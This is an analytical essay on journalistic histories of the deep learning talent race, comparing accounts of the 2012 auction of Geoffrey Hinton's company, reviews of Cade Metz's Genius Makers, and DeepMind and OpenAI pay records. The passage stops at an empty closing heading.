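# Narrative Histories of the Deep Learning Talent Race and the Founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

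## The events and the books that tell them

In about 2012, technology companies began competing to hire the few researchers skilled in deep learning, a contest known here as the deep learning talent race. Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, so that they learn a task without hand-written rules. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu competed first, and OpenAI joined them later. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, feature prominently in the story. The founders of both laboratories wanted to build a machine as capable as the human mind, and at least some of them feared what such a machine might do.

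Most readers who know about these events learned of them from narrative histories, which explain events by following people through scenes chronologically and usually rely on interviews. The best known is *Genius Makers* (2021) by Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times. Other journalists have since written several more, and the same few people appear in nearly all of them.

### Neural networks and the result from Toronto

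A neural network is a program in which many simple units, called nodes, pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Anna Davour, in the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), likens ordinary software to a recipe, a list of steps for making a cake. A neural network learns from examples instead. To train one to recognise dogs, an engineer feeds it a labelled photograph, which passes as numbers through layers of nodes to produce a guess, and measures how far the guess is from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts the connections in every layer slightly, working from the output back to the input, so that the next guess is a little better. After many photographs, the network can recognise a dog it has never seen, without anyone having written down what a dog looks like.

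Neural networks were an old idea by 2012 and had a poor reputation. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, traces them to simple networks that Frank Rosenblatt and others built in the late 1950s. Researchers had no good way to train networks with more adjustable layers, and most of the field had dropped them by the early 1970s. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist who spent most of his career at the University of Toronto, helped revive them in 1986, when he and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could train several layers at once. But neural networks did not reliably beat other methods for another 25 years. According to Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, an excerpt from his book, the researchers who persisted often left the words "neural network" out of the papers they sent to journals to avoid offending colleagues.

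According to Hsu, enough training data and cheap computing power were missing. The web eventually supplied the data, and chips that Nvidia had designed for 3D graphics supplied the computing power. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, used pictures from the web to build ImageNet, a labelled collection of more than 14 million images, and in 2010 she started an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that a program could offer up to five labels for each picture and failed only if none was right.

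By that measure the best entry in the contest's first two years failed on 25.8% of the pictures, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million adjustable values, and Krizhevsky had trained it on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. It failed on 16.4% of the pictures, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up. AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, but by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

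The result mattered to companies because little in the method was specific to photographs. With other data, the same kind of network could learn to transcribe speech, and Hinton's students had had their first successes there. Google and its rivals already had plenty of data and computers, but they lacked people who could make the networks work. There were few to hire because most researchers had spent the previous decades on something else.

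The breakthrough had more contributors than a story with one hero suggests. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had won four image-recognition contests with a neural network that also ran on graphics chips. Hsu includes their work but notes that the datasets were smaller and the wins changed few minds in computer vision.

### AGI and safety worries

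AlexNet could only label photographs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Nobody had anything close to it in 2010, and experts did not agree that it was worth pursuing. Metz writes that Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who led DeepMind, came to disagree about whether AGI was a valid goal even while both worked for Google.

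Safety worries are fears that very capable AI could escape human control or give its owner dangerous power. The first fear is more familiar from the books. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe a party in 2015 where the entrepreneur Elon Musk told Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that intelligent machines would destroy humanity. The second fear is easier to overlook because it can sound like ordinary business rivalry. A founder who says that no one company should control AGI may be worried about that company's power, or may want the control for themselves.

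Concerns about bias, privacy and jobs are separate from fears of runaway machines, though the same authors write about both. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021) reports that a good part of Metz's 2021 conversation about *Genius Makers* at the Computer History Museum dealt with bias, including software that mistook Black women for gorillas and companies that pushed out people who challenged their version of events. Those problems already existed in the AI of the day and did not depend on anything like AGI. A reader who confuses the two subjects is likely to overestimate how much fear of runaway machines the people involved expressed in the early years.

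### Seven events, 2010 to 2016

- 2010: Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy and a designer of computer games, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a former student of Schmidhuber's, and Mustafa Suleyman, who took on much of the practical work of running it. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist, was the first major investor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote online about the dangers of AI, had introduced him to Hassabis.
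- December 2012: Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever agreed to sell their three-person company, DNNresearch, to Google after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid.
- December 2013: Facebook, under its founder Mark Zuckerberg, opened an AI laboratory and made Yann LeCun its director. LeCun, a professor at New York University, had once worked under Hinton in Toronto, where he trained networks to read handwritten numbers. He announced the job on his own Facebook page on 9 December, in a post that Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced two days later.
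- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind. Page had seen its software teach itself to play Atari games.
- May 2014: Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had helped to start Google's own deep learning group, joined Baidu as chief scientist.
- December 2015: Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had put money into DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Sutskever left Google to lead its research, and Greg Brockman, a software engineer, ran the technical side.
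- March 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in Seoul.

Four of the seven events fall within eighteen months, between the end of 2012 and the spring of 2014. DeepMind was founded in 2010, more than two years before that burst of hiring began, so the talent race did not motivate its founders. OpenAI's founders had watched the whole race before they started OpenAI.

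### The accounts

Metz was in Seoul for the AlphaGo match, and Hackford reports that the match gave him the idea for a book. *Genius Makers*, published in March 2021, mainly follows Hinton, with Hassabis as the second main figure, from the years when few people took neural networks seriously to the contest among Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. The publisher, Penguin Random House, says Metz based the book on hundreds of interviews.

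Metz returned to the subject in December 2023 with three colleagues at the New York Times, Karen Weise, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac. Their long article draws on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, and Musk is the closest it has to a main character. It opens with the quarrel between Musk and Page, goes back to DeepMind's search for money in 2010, and continues to November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman.

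ChatGPT, the chatbot that made OpenAI famous, appeared after *Genius Makers* and before the article. The publisher's summary of the book lists worries about "privacy, security, bias, and prejudice", while the article focuses on whether AI will elevate the world or destroy it. A publisher's summary is a poor guide to a book, and the difference may be partly due to length, since an article has room for only one theme. But the book and the article cover many of the same events, and someone who knows only the article could easily suppose that fear of extinction had been the main subject all along.

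Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, published *Supremacy* in September 2024. She pairs Altman with Hassabis and tells how each started with high ideals and came to depend on a large company, Altman on Microsoft and Hassabis on Google. The pairing is partly a writer's device. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of the book found surprisingly little direct conflict between the two men, apart from one tense dinner in 2020.

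Three books followed in 2025. Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley* (March) is mostly about the boom after ChatGPT. Rivlin gained access to it through the investor Reid Hoffman, and he says in the Next Big Idea Club's *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond* that his book centres on Inflection, the company Hoffman and Suleyman founded in 2022. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (May) is a biography of Altman, who cooperated with her. W. W. Norton's page for the book puts the number of interviews at more than two hundred.

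Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same day as Hagey's book, is about OpenAI itself and goes furthest beyond the executives. Hao interviewed around 260 people and used correspondence and other documents, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the book. Besides engineers, she includes data workers in Kenya and water campaigners in Chile, according to the book's Open Library page.

The most recent book is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), a biography of Hassabis, who spoke with Mallaby for more than thirty hours. Mallaby also drew on Sutskever, Hinton and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis, according to the page *The Infinity Machine* from the Council on Foreign Relations, the research institute where Mallaby is a fellow. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) places the book on the boundary between history and journalism, particularly in its chapters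 on the 2020s, which lack the benefit of hindsight.

These seven accounts are not fully independent, because some share an author or a source. Metz wrote one and co-wrote another. Hinton talked to both Metz and Mallaby. Suleyman talked to the Times reporters and to Mallaby, and he co-founded the company at the centre of Rivlin's book. When two accounts agree about what someone said in private, both may rely on the same person's memory.

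### Recollections, documents and other evidence

A recollection is what a participant tells an interviewer or a court about events years earlier. A document of the time is an email, paper, forum post, contract or filing that someone wrote when the events took place. The two can differ greatly, as they do for the sale of Hinton's company. University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), a press release dated 12 March, quotes Hinton as "extremely excited" to keep his research in Toronto while helping Google. It mentions neither a price nor an auction. The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) reported the same day that nobody had disclosed the financial details. Readers depend on Metz for the account of Hinton watching the bids arrive in a hotel room. Metz published eight years later and relied heavily on what Hinton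 told him.

A single story can mix facts taken from documents with facts taken from people's accounts. The Times reporters relied on three people familiar with Baidu's opening offer to describe it, and a few lines later they took the early bids from documents detailing the auction. Readers can easily miss the difference unless they check the attribution.

Documents from the time also have weaknesses. People write press releases to please, and early reports can be wrong or incomplete. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*, a 2014 notice from the Swiss university USI, gives a lower price for DeepMind than the $650 million in the Times article. But few sources are more reliable for dates. The notice dates the purchase to 26 January 2014, while the reviewer at Digitopoly, writing twelve years later, places it in 2013.

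Recollections are good for motives and unrecorded conversations. Documents from the time are good for dates, sums of money, and what people were willing to write before they knew the outcome. Pay and hiring data are good for judging the size of the race because they include many researchers whom no book mentions. Sworn testimony, much of it from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, is good for testing recollections because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and face opposing lawyers who may have the old emails.

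## Genius Makers and the auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company

Most of the interviews behind *Genius Makers* began as news reporting. Calum Chace, a writer on AI who reviewed the book, says Metz did 400 interviews over eight years for Wired and the New York Times, and another 100 for the book. Gilbey (2021), reviewing it for Times Higher Education, puts the total at more than 400. The Financial Times's reviewer, in an extract on the review site Book Marks, says Metz interviewed more than 400 people. That is probably too many, since a reporter who covers one subject for eight years interviews the same people repeatedly.

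By early 2013, eight years before *Genius Makers* was published in March 2021, Hinton had sold his company and DeepMind was in its third year. Metz could report later events, including the AlphaGo match in Seoul, as they happened, but he depended on documents and people's memories for the earlier ones.

Metz's father was an engineer and programmer at IBM, and Metz studied English at Duke University while taking courses in computer science. He worked as a researcher and fact-checker at PC Magazine, then moved to Wired, where he first came across the people in his book. Norman's (2022) review for a journal of science and Christian faith, also titled *Genius Makers*, quotes the acknowledgments, where Metz calls it a book "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it".

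### How the book is built

The table of contents on Barnes & Noble's *Genius Makers* page lists a prologue and 21 chapters in four parts. The story takes up about 312 pages, followed by acknowledgments, a timeline, a list of "The Players", thirty pages of notes and an index.

The prologue, "The Man Who Didn't Sit Down", is set in December 2012 and follows Hinton across North America to the sale of his company. Hinton had injured his back as a teenager and had given up sitting in 2005. Finkle writes in *In 'Genius Makers' Cade Metz Tells Tale...*, a page for Nvidia's AI podcast, that the move to Google is Metz's favourite anecdote.

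Chapter 1 then goes back to July 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the Perceptron, an early neural network running on a $2 million computer at the Weather Bureau in Washington. Rosenblatt fed in cards marked on the left or on the right, and after fifty cards the program could nearly always tell which was which. The New York Times, where Metz is a reporter, wrote the next morning that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt came to resent the coverage and blamed the press for much of the hostility he met from other scientists.

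The other chapters of Part One, among them "Rejection" and "Breakthrough", cover the decades in which Hinton and a few others kept working on an idea that most of their colleagues had given up. Metz writes that the University of Toronto spent years refusing Hinton's request to hire a second professor in his field, and that Hinton imagined his colleagues thinking one crazy person was enough. Readers have already seen the auction in the prologue, and the first chapter mentions "that $44 million moment" again, so each rejection looks like a mistake that the market will correct. In the 1990s nobody knew how things would turn out, and the sceptics had reason to doubt the idea because the networks of the day did not reliably beat other methods.

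Part Two, "Who Owns Intelligence?", is about the companies' rush to hire. Its first chapter, "Rivalry", has the subtitle "Hello, this is Mark, from Facebook." In Norman's summary, the companies understood the value of deep learning but could not develop it without the leading researchers, who were few. Gilbey retells the story of a researcher who was due to take the train home from a conference. Instead, a private jet flew him across the Atlantic for meetings and then brought him home at the hour the train arrived. Gilbey also points out that several major innovators turned the companies down, stayed at their universities and used their market value to negotiate terms. He connects this with the well-funded laboratories that companies opened near academic centres.

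Part Three, "Turmoil", covers faked images, China, racial bias, military work and false news on Facebook. Part Four is about whether machines will take over all human work and whether anyone will build AGI. It ends with Hinton, in a chapter that Chace found "genuinely moving". Gilbey describes the book's arrangement as more thematic than strictly chronological, which best fits Part Three, where the chapters overlap in time. Chace identifies five phases in the story, though the book is not divided by them. The last phase begins with BERT, a language program that Google released in 2018.

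### Where safety worries come in

DeepMind's founders raise safety worries by page 116, more than a third of the way through the book and near the end of Part One, when they set conditions for selling their company. The two later chapters that deal with AGI most directly, "Anti-Hype" (15 pages) and "Religion" (17 pages), make up about a tenth of the book. The subtitle of "Anti-Hype", "He could produce something evil by accident", is a remark Musk made about Page. "Bigotry", on bias, has 11 pages, "Weaponization", on military use, has 12, and "Rivalry" has 14. Part Three as a whole, which is mostly about harms that AI was already causing or helping to cause, has about 60.

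Chapter lengths are a crude measure, because Musk's warnings also appear outside the two chapters, in Part Three, and "Religion" is at least as much about ambition as about fear. In a passage Norman quotes from that chapter, the roboticist Sergey Levine explains why people wanted to build AGI. He compares belief in it to a religion and says this belief drove some researchers forward "in a very real way".

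Musk is the book's main voice of alarm. Norman calls him a surprising advocate of caution, and even the weapons chapter's subtitle refers to his comment that AI could cause a third world war. Hinton, the main character, had not yet joined him. In a 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, Hinton dated his strong interest in AI safety to a "eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, twenty months after the book came out. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, he attributed this interest to a Google system that had managed to explain why a joke was funny, and to his realisation of how much faster digital machines can share what they learn than people can.

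Norman came away from the book thinking that many of the people in it had "very little concern" for the harm their work might do and wanted only fame and fortune. He teaches computer science at a Christian university and was reading with ethics in mind, so his reaction may not be typical. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 New York Times article, in which Metz and colleagues centred the story on the paradox that some of the people who say they fear AI most are also among the keenest to build it. A reader can apparently finish *Genius Makers* without seeing that paradox.

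### What reviewers praised and missed

Reviewers in 2021 mostly liked the book for its access and its characters. Gilbey had interviewed at least four of the people in it. He recognised them on the page and took this as a sign that the wider narrative was probably accurate too. This is weak evidence, since a writer can capture someone's manner exactly and still get the order of events wrong. Gilbey also expected academic researchers to treat the interviews as "a seam of pure gold", though for now they have only the parts Metz chose to print.

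The usual complaint was that the book did not explain the technology well enough, and Chace wished that Metz had tried harder. Metz repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that work he could explain to a layperson would not have been worth a Nobel Prize. Chace answers with another Feynman remark, that people who cannot explain a thing have not understood it. James Fallows, more neutrally, wrote in the New York Times Book Review that the technical debates form a background to profiles and "corporate-drama scenes". But the Los Angeles Times reviewer, in *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future*, thought Metz explained just enough for readers to follow the human dilemmas.

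The first chapter, reproduced on Random House's page for *Genius Makers* (2021), is better than Chace's complaint suggests. Metz describes a machine that Rosenblatt finished in 1960, with 400 light sensors that were each pointed at one spot on a card. To learn the letter A, the machine gave a high weight to any spot that was black more often than white. It then recognised a new A if most of the heavily weighted spots were dark. Metz adds that this method did not work on handwriting. His explanation clearly shows why the idea was promising and why it stalled. But this machine was far simpler than AlexNet, so Chace may well be right about the later chapters.

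The Washington Post's reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks, noted that Metz leaves people out and overlooks contributions, but thought this would bother only readers who already know the outline of the story. This is not very reassuring, because the book is for readers who don't know the outline, and they can't tell that anyone is missing.

The Financial Times's reviewer had the sharpest criticism, writing that Metz mentions that the field is overwhelmingly male but does not spell out the consequences, does not press the leading researchers about their systems' limits or energy use, and leaves their ambition to build AGI "largely unchallenged". Random House quotes the same review's praise for Metz's "extensive access and meticulous research" but omits the criticism. The access and the lack of challenge may be connected, because a reporter who needs people to describe private meetings to him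 has a reason not to cross-examine them. Chace, however, thinks Metz is warm towards the researchers simply because he likes them, and finds him noticeably cooler about Zuckerberg and about Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman.

Reviewers disagreed about whether Metz had an opinion about AGI. Chace complains that Metz never gives his own assessment of how far AI has really advanced, but the Los Angeles Times's reviewer writes that he "clearly sides" with those who expect AGI late or never. Metz did hold such a view, since according to Hackford he told the Computer History Museum in March 2021 that machines were not even close to human-like general intelligence. He probably conveyed this view through the book's arrangement. Calling the chapter on AGI "Religion" implies a judgement, even if he never states one.

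Much of the Los Angeles Times review is about bias and surveillance. *Machines that learn*, the review in The Christian Science Monitor, describes Metz as focusing less on the ethics of AI than on how researchers reached the present moment. The chapter lengths support the Monitor's description, since about four fifths of the pages lie outside Part Three.

### The auction, step by step

Metz has told the story of the auction twice, which makes it a good test of his method. The fuller version is the 2021 excerpt in Wired.

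In the autumn of 2012 Hinton and his two students published the nine-page paper on AlexNet. Within days Kai Yu, a Baidu researcher who had met Hinton at an academic workshop in Canada, wrote to him and introduced him to a Baidu vice president. The vice president offered $12 million for Hinton and the students to work for Baidu for a few years. Other companies were already calling Toronto to ask what it would take to hire them. Hinton asked Baidu whether he could seek other offers first, and Baidu agreed.

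Hinton then formed a company, DNNresearch, with his two students. They had realised that large firms would pay far more to acquire a business than to hire three academics. The field calls buying a company mainly to employ its staff an acqui-hire. DNNresearch had no product and no plan to make one, and its website showed only its name. A Toronto lawyer told Hinton that he could seek a high price by hiring a professional negotiator or holding an auction. Hinton chose an auction because a negotiator might annoy the buyers.

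Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for the company. The auction took place at a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe during the field's main annual conference, then called NIPS. Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, flew in on his own plane. He and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, took the three researchers to dinner on Hinton's 65th birthday, mainly to assess the two students, whom they had never met. Yu met with them separately. The bidders never gathered in one place, and Hinton did not tell any of them who the others were.

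Companies sent their bids to Hinton's Gmail account. Microsoft had objected beforehand that Google, which runs Gmail, could read its rivals' offers. Hinton had made the same point to his students, more as a joke about Google's power than as a serious worry, and everyone went ahead. He read the bids in room 731 on a laptop set on an upturned rubbish bin so that he could type standing up.

After each bid, the others had one hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. The hour ran from the time stamp on the email with the latest bid, and if nobody raised, the auction was over. Bidders gained nothing by answering early, and bids arrived a minute or two before each deadline. At that pace, going from $22 million to $44 million by the minimum raise would take 22 bids and nearly 22 hours, which is probably why Hinton later cut the time limit to thirty minutes.

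DeepMind could not compete in cash, so it offered its own shares, and it soon dropped out. Microsoft left as the price approached $20 million, came back, and left again at about $22 million, half an hour after Hinton had paused the auction to talk to one of the bidders. Google and Baidu kept bidding. At $24 million an executive in Beijing took over the bidding from Yu. The price passed $35 million, and from $40 million it rose in steps of $1 million. Close to midnight, Hinton suspended the auction for the night at $44 million. The next day he emailed to say that the auction would restart late, and about an hour later he emailed again to say that it was over and he was selling to Google. The Google team thought he was joking, because higher bids were clearly coming.

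An auction with rising bids normally ends when the second-keenest buyer gives up, but this one stopped at $44 million with both companies still bidding, so either might have paid more. Metz does not say which company bid last. Since they were alternating, one must have offered $44 million and the other $43 million.

The auction was also not quite an open contest. Metz reports that Hinton "later admitted" he had wanted Google all along, although he and his students had debated which company to join and joked about whether two vapour trails crossing above the mountains pointed to Google's home town of Mountain View. Yu had guessed Hinton's preference, partly because Hinton's back would keep him from travelling to China. If Hinton's admission is accurate, Baidu mainly made Google pay more. Yu was content anyway, because the bidding had convinced his superiors that deep learning mattered.

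### The second telling

When Metz returned to the auction in 2023 with his three colleagues at the New York Times, several details had changed.

| | Metz, 2021 excerpt | Metz and colleagues, 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's $12 million offer | Baidu agrees that Hinton may seek other offers | Hinton turns Baidu down |
| Hinton's advisers | A Toronto lawyer | Lawyers and experts on acquisitions |
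| Microsoft first leaves | On the way to about $20 million | After the price passes $30 million |
| Microsoft returns | Before $22 million | At $37 million |
| Microsoft leaves for good | At about $22 million | Some time after $37 million |
| Price at the end | $44 million | $44 million |

The two versions of Baidu's offer are only just compatible. Hinton never took the $12 million, and a writer short of space could describe that as turning it down. In the excerpt, however, Hinton doesn't reject the offer but asks Baidu whether he can look for a better one, and Baidu agrees. In the article, he refuses the offer, and the money makes him wonder how much he is worth. The Times reporters give a source for the size of the offer but none for the refusal.

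The figures for Microsoft cannot both be right. In one account, only Baidu and Google were left after $22 million, but in the other, Microsoft quit after $30 million and returned at $37 million. In both, Microsoft leaves, comes back and leaves again. It looks as though someone remembered the order of events correctly but got the sums wrong.

The article is the safer source here. Metz and colleagues cite documents for the bids of $20 million and $25 million, but the Microsoft figures come in the next sentence, which that attribution does not strictly cover. Still, $37 million is an oddly exact number to recall after eleven years, so it probably comes from the same documents. Metz had published a different sequence two years earlier, and the article neither mentions nor explains the discrepancy.

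In the 2021 version, the second half of the auction is a contest between an American company and a Chinese one, which suits a book about an arms race. In the 2023 version, Microsoft was still willing to pay $37 million, more than three times Baidu's first offer, so three of the world's largest technology companies, rather than two, thought the three researchers were worth that much.

Few people could have corrected the first version, because Hinton hid the bidders from one another and only he and his two students saw all the bids as they happened. Yu knew at least Baidu's early bids, and his counterparts at Microsoft knew their own. Hinton had also signed confidentiality contracts with Microsoft, Baidu and Google. When someone asked him in 2017 who had bid, he said he had contracts with those three and left out DeepMind. Metz did not publish the full list until 2021.

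This auction should have been easy to reconstruct, because every bid was a time-stamped email and the rules depended on the time stamps. Few private business deals leave such a complete record. Yet a careful reporter still printed a sequence that the documents appear to contradict, so the books' many scenes with no written record, such as dinners, parties, walks and conversations on planes, deserve more caution.

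The most vivid details don't help in judging the rest of the account. Hinton often fell ill in thin, dry air, so he laid a mattress between the hotel beds, stretched an ironing board and other long objects across the gap, draped wet towels over them and slept underneath. Whenever Yu came by, the students had to take it apart and hide it so that a bidder would not think Hinton old and decrepit. The story is very likely true, but only three people could confirm it, and no other part of the account depends on it. Historians are more likely to reuse the sums of money, and those are the details that changed.

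The Los Angeles Times review of *Genius Makers* also introduced errors. It gave the sale price as $43 million and named LeCun, instead of Krizhevsky and Sutskever, as Hinton's partner on the 2012 research paper. Most other accounts give the price as $44 million, including The New Yorker's profile of Hinton, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*.

### Why Hinton sold, and why he stopped

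In the excerpt, Metz presents Hinton as a reluctant businessman. His students talked him into starting the company, and he ended the auction because the right home for his research mattered more to him than the highest price. Metz calls Hinton and his two students "academics, not entrepreneurs", more loyal to their idea than to anything else. The article describes their motive as mixed, since they wanted to work for Google "and the money was staggering."

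Hinton's own account in 2025 is much more direct about money. He told Bartlett that he has a son with learning difficulties and needed several million dollars to be sure his son would never end up on the street. He could not earn that as an academic. He had tried teaching an online course for Coursera, hoping it would pay well, but "there was no money in that". He concluded that the only way left was to sell himself to a big company.

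The two explanations can both be true, because one explains why Hinton sold the company and the other why he stopped the auction. If the three partners shared the money equally, which none of these accounts confirms, Baidu's $12 million would have brought Hinton $4 million before tax, barely the sum he says he needed. At $44 million, his share would have been more than $14 million. By the last night, the bidding had far exceeded his need, so he could consider where he wanted to work. He bought an island in Georgian Bay in 2013, after the sale, according to The New Yorker's profile.

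Still, the stories differ about who had the idea. In the 2021 version, the students persuade a doubtful Hinton, whereas in the 2025 version he decides that he must sell himself and says he "fortunately" had two brilliant students. Hinton was 77 when he gave the second version, more than twelve years after the events. Family need is also a more sympathetic reason than a wish for money, though that hardly makes it false, and he had reason to keep it private while his son was younger. Neither version mentions worries about AI safety. Hinton chose Google because he wanted to work there, and by his own account he did not begin to worry seriously about AI for another ten years.

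Hinton also described the deal a little differently from Metz. When Bartlett said that Google had acquired Hinton's technology, Hinton agreed and added that it had acquired some other technology. The company had no product, but it had working methods for training networks, and Google was buying those along with the people who understood them.

### Starting gun or early sign

On the flight to Beijing after the conference, Yu met Li Deng, a Microsoft researcher who had played a part in Microsoft's bid. They stood at the back of the cabin for hours and talked about deep learning, each trying to find out what the other knew without admitting that his own employer had taken part in the auction. According to Metz, both men knew, though neither said it, that the auction had been "like a starting gun" for a global arms race.

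What two people left unsaid is weak evidence for that claim. One or both of them presumably told Metz about the flight years later, when everyone knew a race had followed. The 2023 article uses milder wording, calling the auction an "unmistakable sign" that rich companies were determined to buy the best AI researchers. This implies that the auction revealed something already under way, rather than starting the race as a starting gun would.

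Metz's evidence mostly supports the milder version. Baidu had hired Yu and offered $12 million before the auction, and other companies were calling Toronto at the same time. Microsoft already employed Deng, and Google already had its own deep learning group. All of them had just seen AlexNet's result, which would have been just as striking if Hinton had accepted Baidu's first offer. According to the article, Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of 2012, within weeks of the auction, even though Facebook had not bid in it.

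The auction may still have made the competition fiercer for those who took part. Yu believed it changed minds at Baidu. According to *Genius Makers*, Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he understood what the auction meant and decided he had no choice but to sell. DeepMind had just bid its shares against other companies' cash and lost, so he had seen first-hand what he was competing against.

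But secrecy limited how far the effect could spread. The bidders did not know for certain who their rivals were, and the University of Toronto gave no price when it announced the sale in March 2013. The deal could alarm four companies, but so few people knew its details that the rest of the industry could not have learned from it alone what a deep learning researcher was worth.

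## What pay records and hiring studies show

Some records of the talent race are public, although the companies that bid for Hinton's start-up kept their prices secret. During the years the books describe, British law required DeepMind, as a larger private company, to file accounts, and American law required OpenAI, as a tax-exempt organisation, to disclose what it paid its best-paid staff. Economists have also followed the careers of thousands of researchers, most of whom the books do not mention.

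### DeepMind's staff costs

DeepMind spent £44.2 million on "staff costs and other related costs" in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017). This category also includes travel, office hardware and software, and presumably shares given to staff, so it overstates salaries. Later reports put the figure at about £200 million for 2017 (eFinancialCareers, *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London*, 2019), £398 million for 2018 (Bloomberg, *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, 2019), and £468 million for 2019 (The Standard, *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*).

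Headcounts are harder to find. Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff* reports headcounts for 2016 and 2017 from a job advert and a radio interview with Hassabis. The next headcount is a count of LinkedIn profiles.

| Year | Staff and related costs | Employees | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £44.2m | no figure | |
| 2016 | £104.7m | about 350 (December 2016) | £299,000 |
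| 2017 | £200m | about 700 (December 2017) | £286,000 |
| 2018 | £398m | 838 (LinkedIn, 2019) | £475,000 |
| 2019 | £468m | about 1,000 (when the accounts came out) | £468,000 |
| 2021 | £969.4m | no figure | |
| 2022 | £594.5m | no figure | |
| 2023 | £826.2m | no figure | |
| 2024 | £1,011.9m | no figure | |

eFinancialCareers concluded that pay was "basically doubling every year". The total bill was doubling, but in 2017 the number of employees doubled too, and the cost of each one hardly changed. In 2018 the bill doubled again while the headcount grew by only a fifth, so that year the cost per employee did rise sharply.

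The size of that rise is uncertain because each figure in the table is a whole year's costs divided by the headcount on one day. Someone who joins in November adds a full person to the December headcount but only a few weeks of salary to the year's costs. Using the average of successive headcounts instead gives about £381,000 for 2017 and £518,000 for 2018, an increase of 36% rather than 66%.

DeepMind's total staff costs for the 2020s are a poor guide to its hiring. It reported a 39% fall between 2021 and 2022 and a 39% rise in 2023, but its accounts give no headcount for comparison. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 says that other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, employ all of its staff and charge DeepMind for them. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that DeepMind has roughly 1,000 to 2,000 staff in Britain. If that is right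 and the 2024 staff costs cover only those people, the average cost per person was between £500,000 and £1 million.

By 2018 Google was spending about as much on DeepMind's staff in one year as it had reportedly paid for the whole company in 2014. Payroll became the larger expense within a few years, although the purchase makes a more dramatic story.

### OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its tax returns name its best-paid employees. Metz (2018) found the 2016 return and reported in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* that Sutskever had received more than $1.9 million. He called high pay for AI experts one of Silicon Valley's "poorest kept secrets". ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page also has the later returns. The figures below exclude benefits, which were small.

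| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 | not listed | not listed |
| Pieter Abbeel | $425,000 | $658,077 | not listed |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |
| Diederik Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 |

Sutskever's $1.9 million consisted of a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus, according to the tax return reproduced by the data site Siviq. Goodfellow had a salary of $208,243 and a bonus of $600,000, and Abbeel had $175,000 and $250,000. Nobody else listed received a bonus. These were probably payments for joining, since 2016 was the laboratory's first full year, but the return gives no reason for them.

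The three researchers received about 44% of what OpenAI spent on pay, benefits and payroll taxes that year, when it had 52 employees. Many of the others probably worked for only part of the year, which exaggerates the gap in pay. Even so, OpenAI paid a few people far more than the rest, which fits the books' picture of a race for a handful of stars. OpenAI also spent $2.3 million on cloud computing in 2016, a third of what it spent on people.

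A year later the money was more evenly spread. Sutskever's pay had fallen by more than half, but five researchers earned over $500,000, up from two. Metz's article therefore described an unusual year. Sutskever told Metz that he expected pay at OpenAI to rise, but that same year his own dropped to $175,000, the same as Brockman's. The returns don't give a reason. He may have accepted less cash in the hope of getting shares later, but this is a guess.

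The returns become much less useful from 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company that took over most of the payroll. ProPublica's list for 2024 consists almost entirely of directors and officers.

### The price of a researcher

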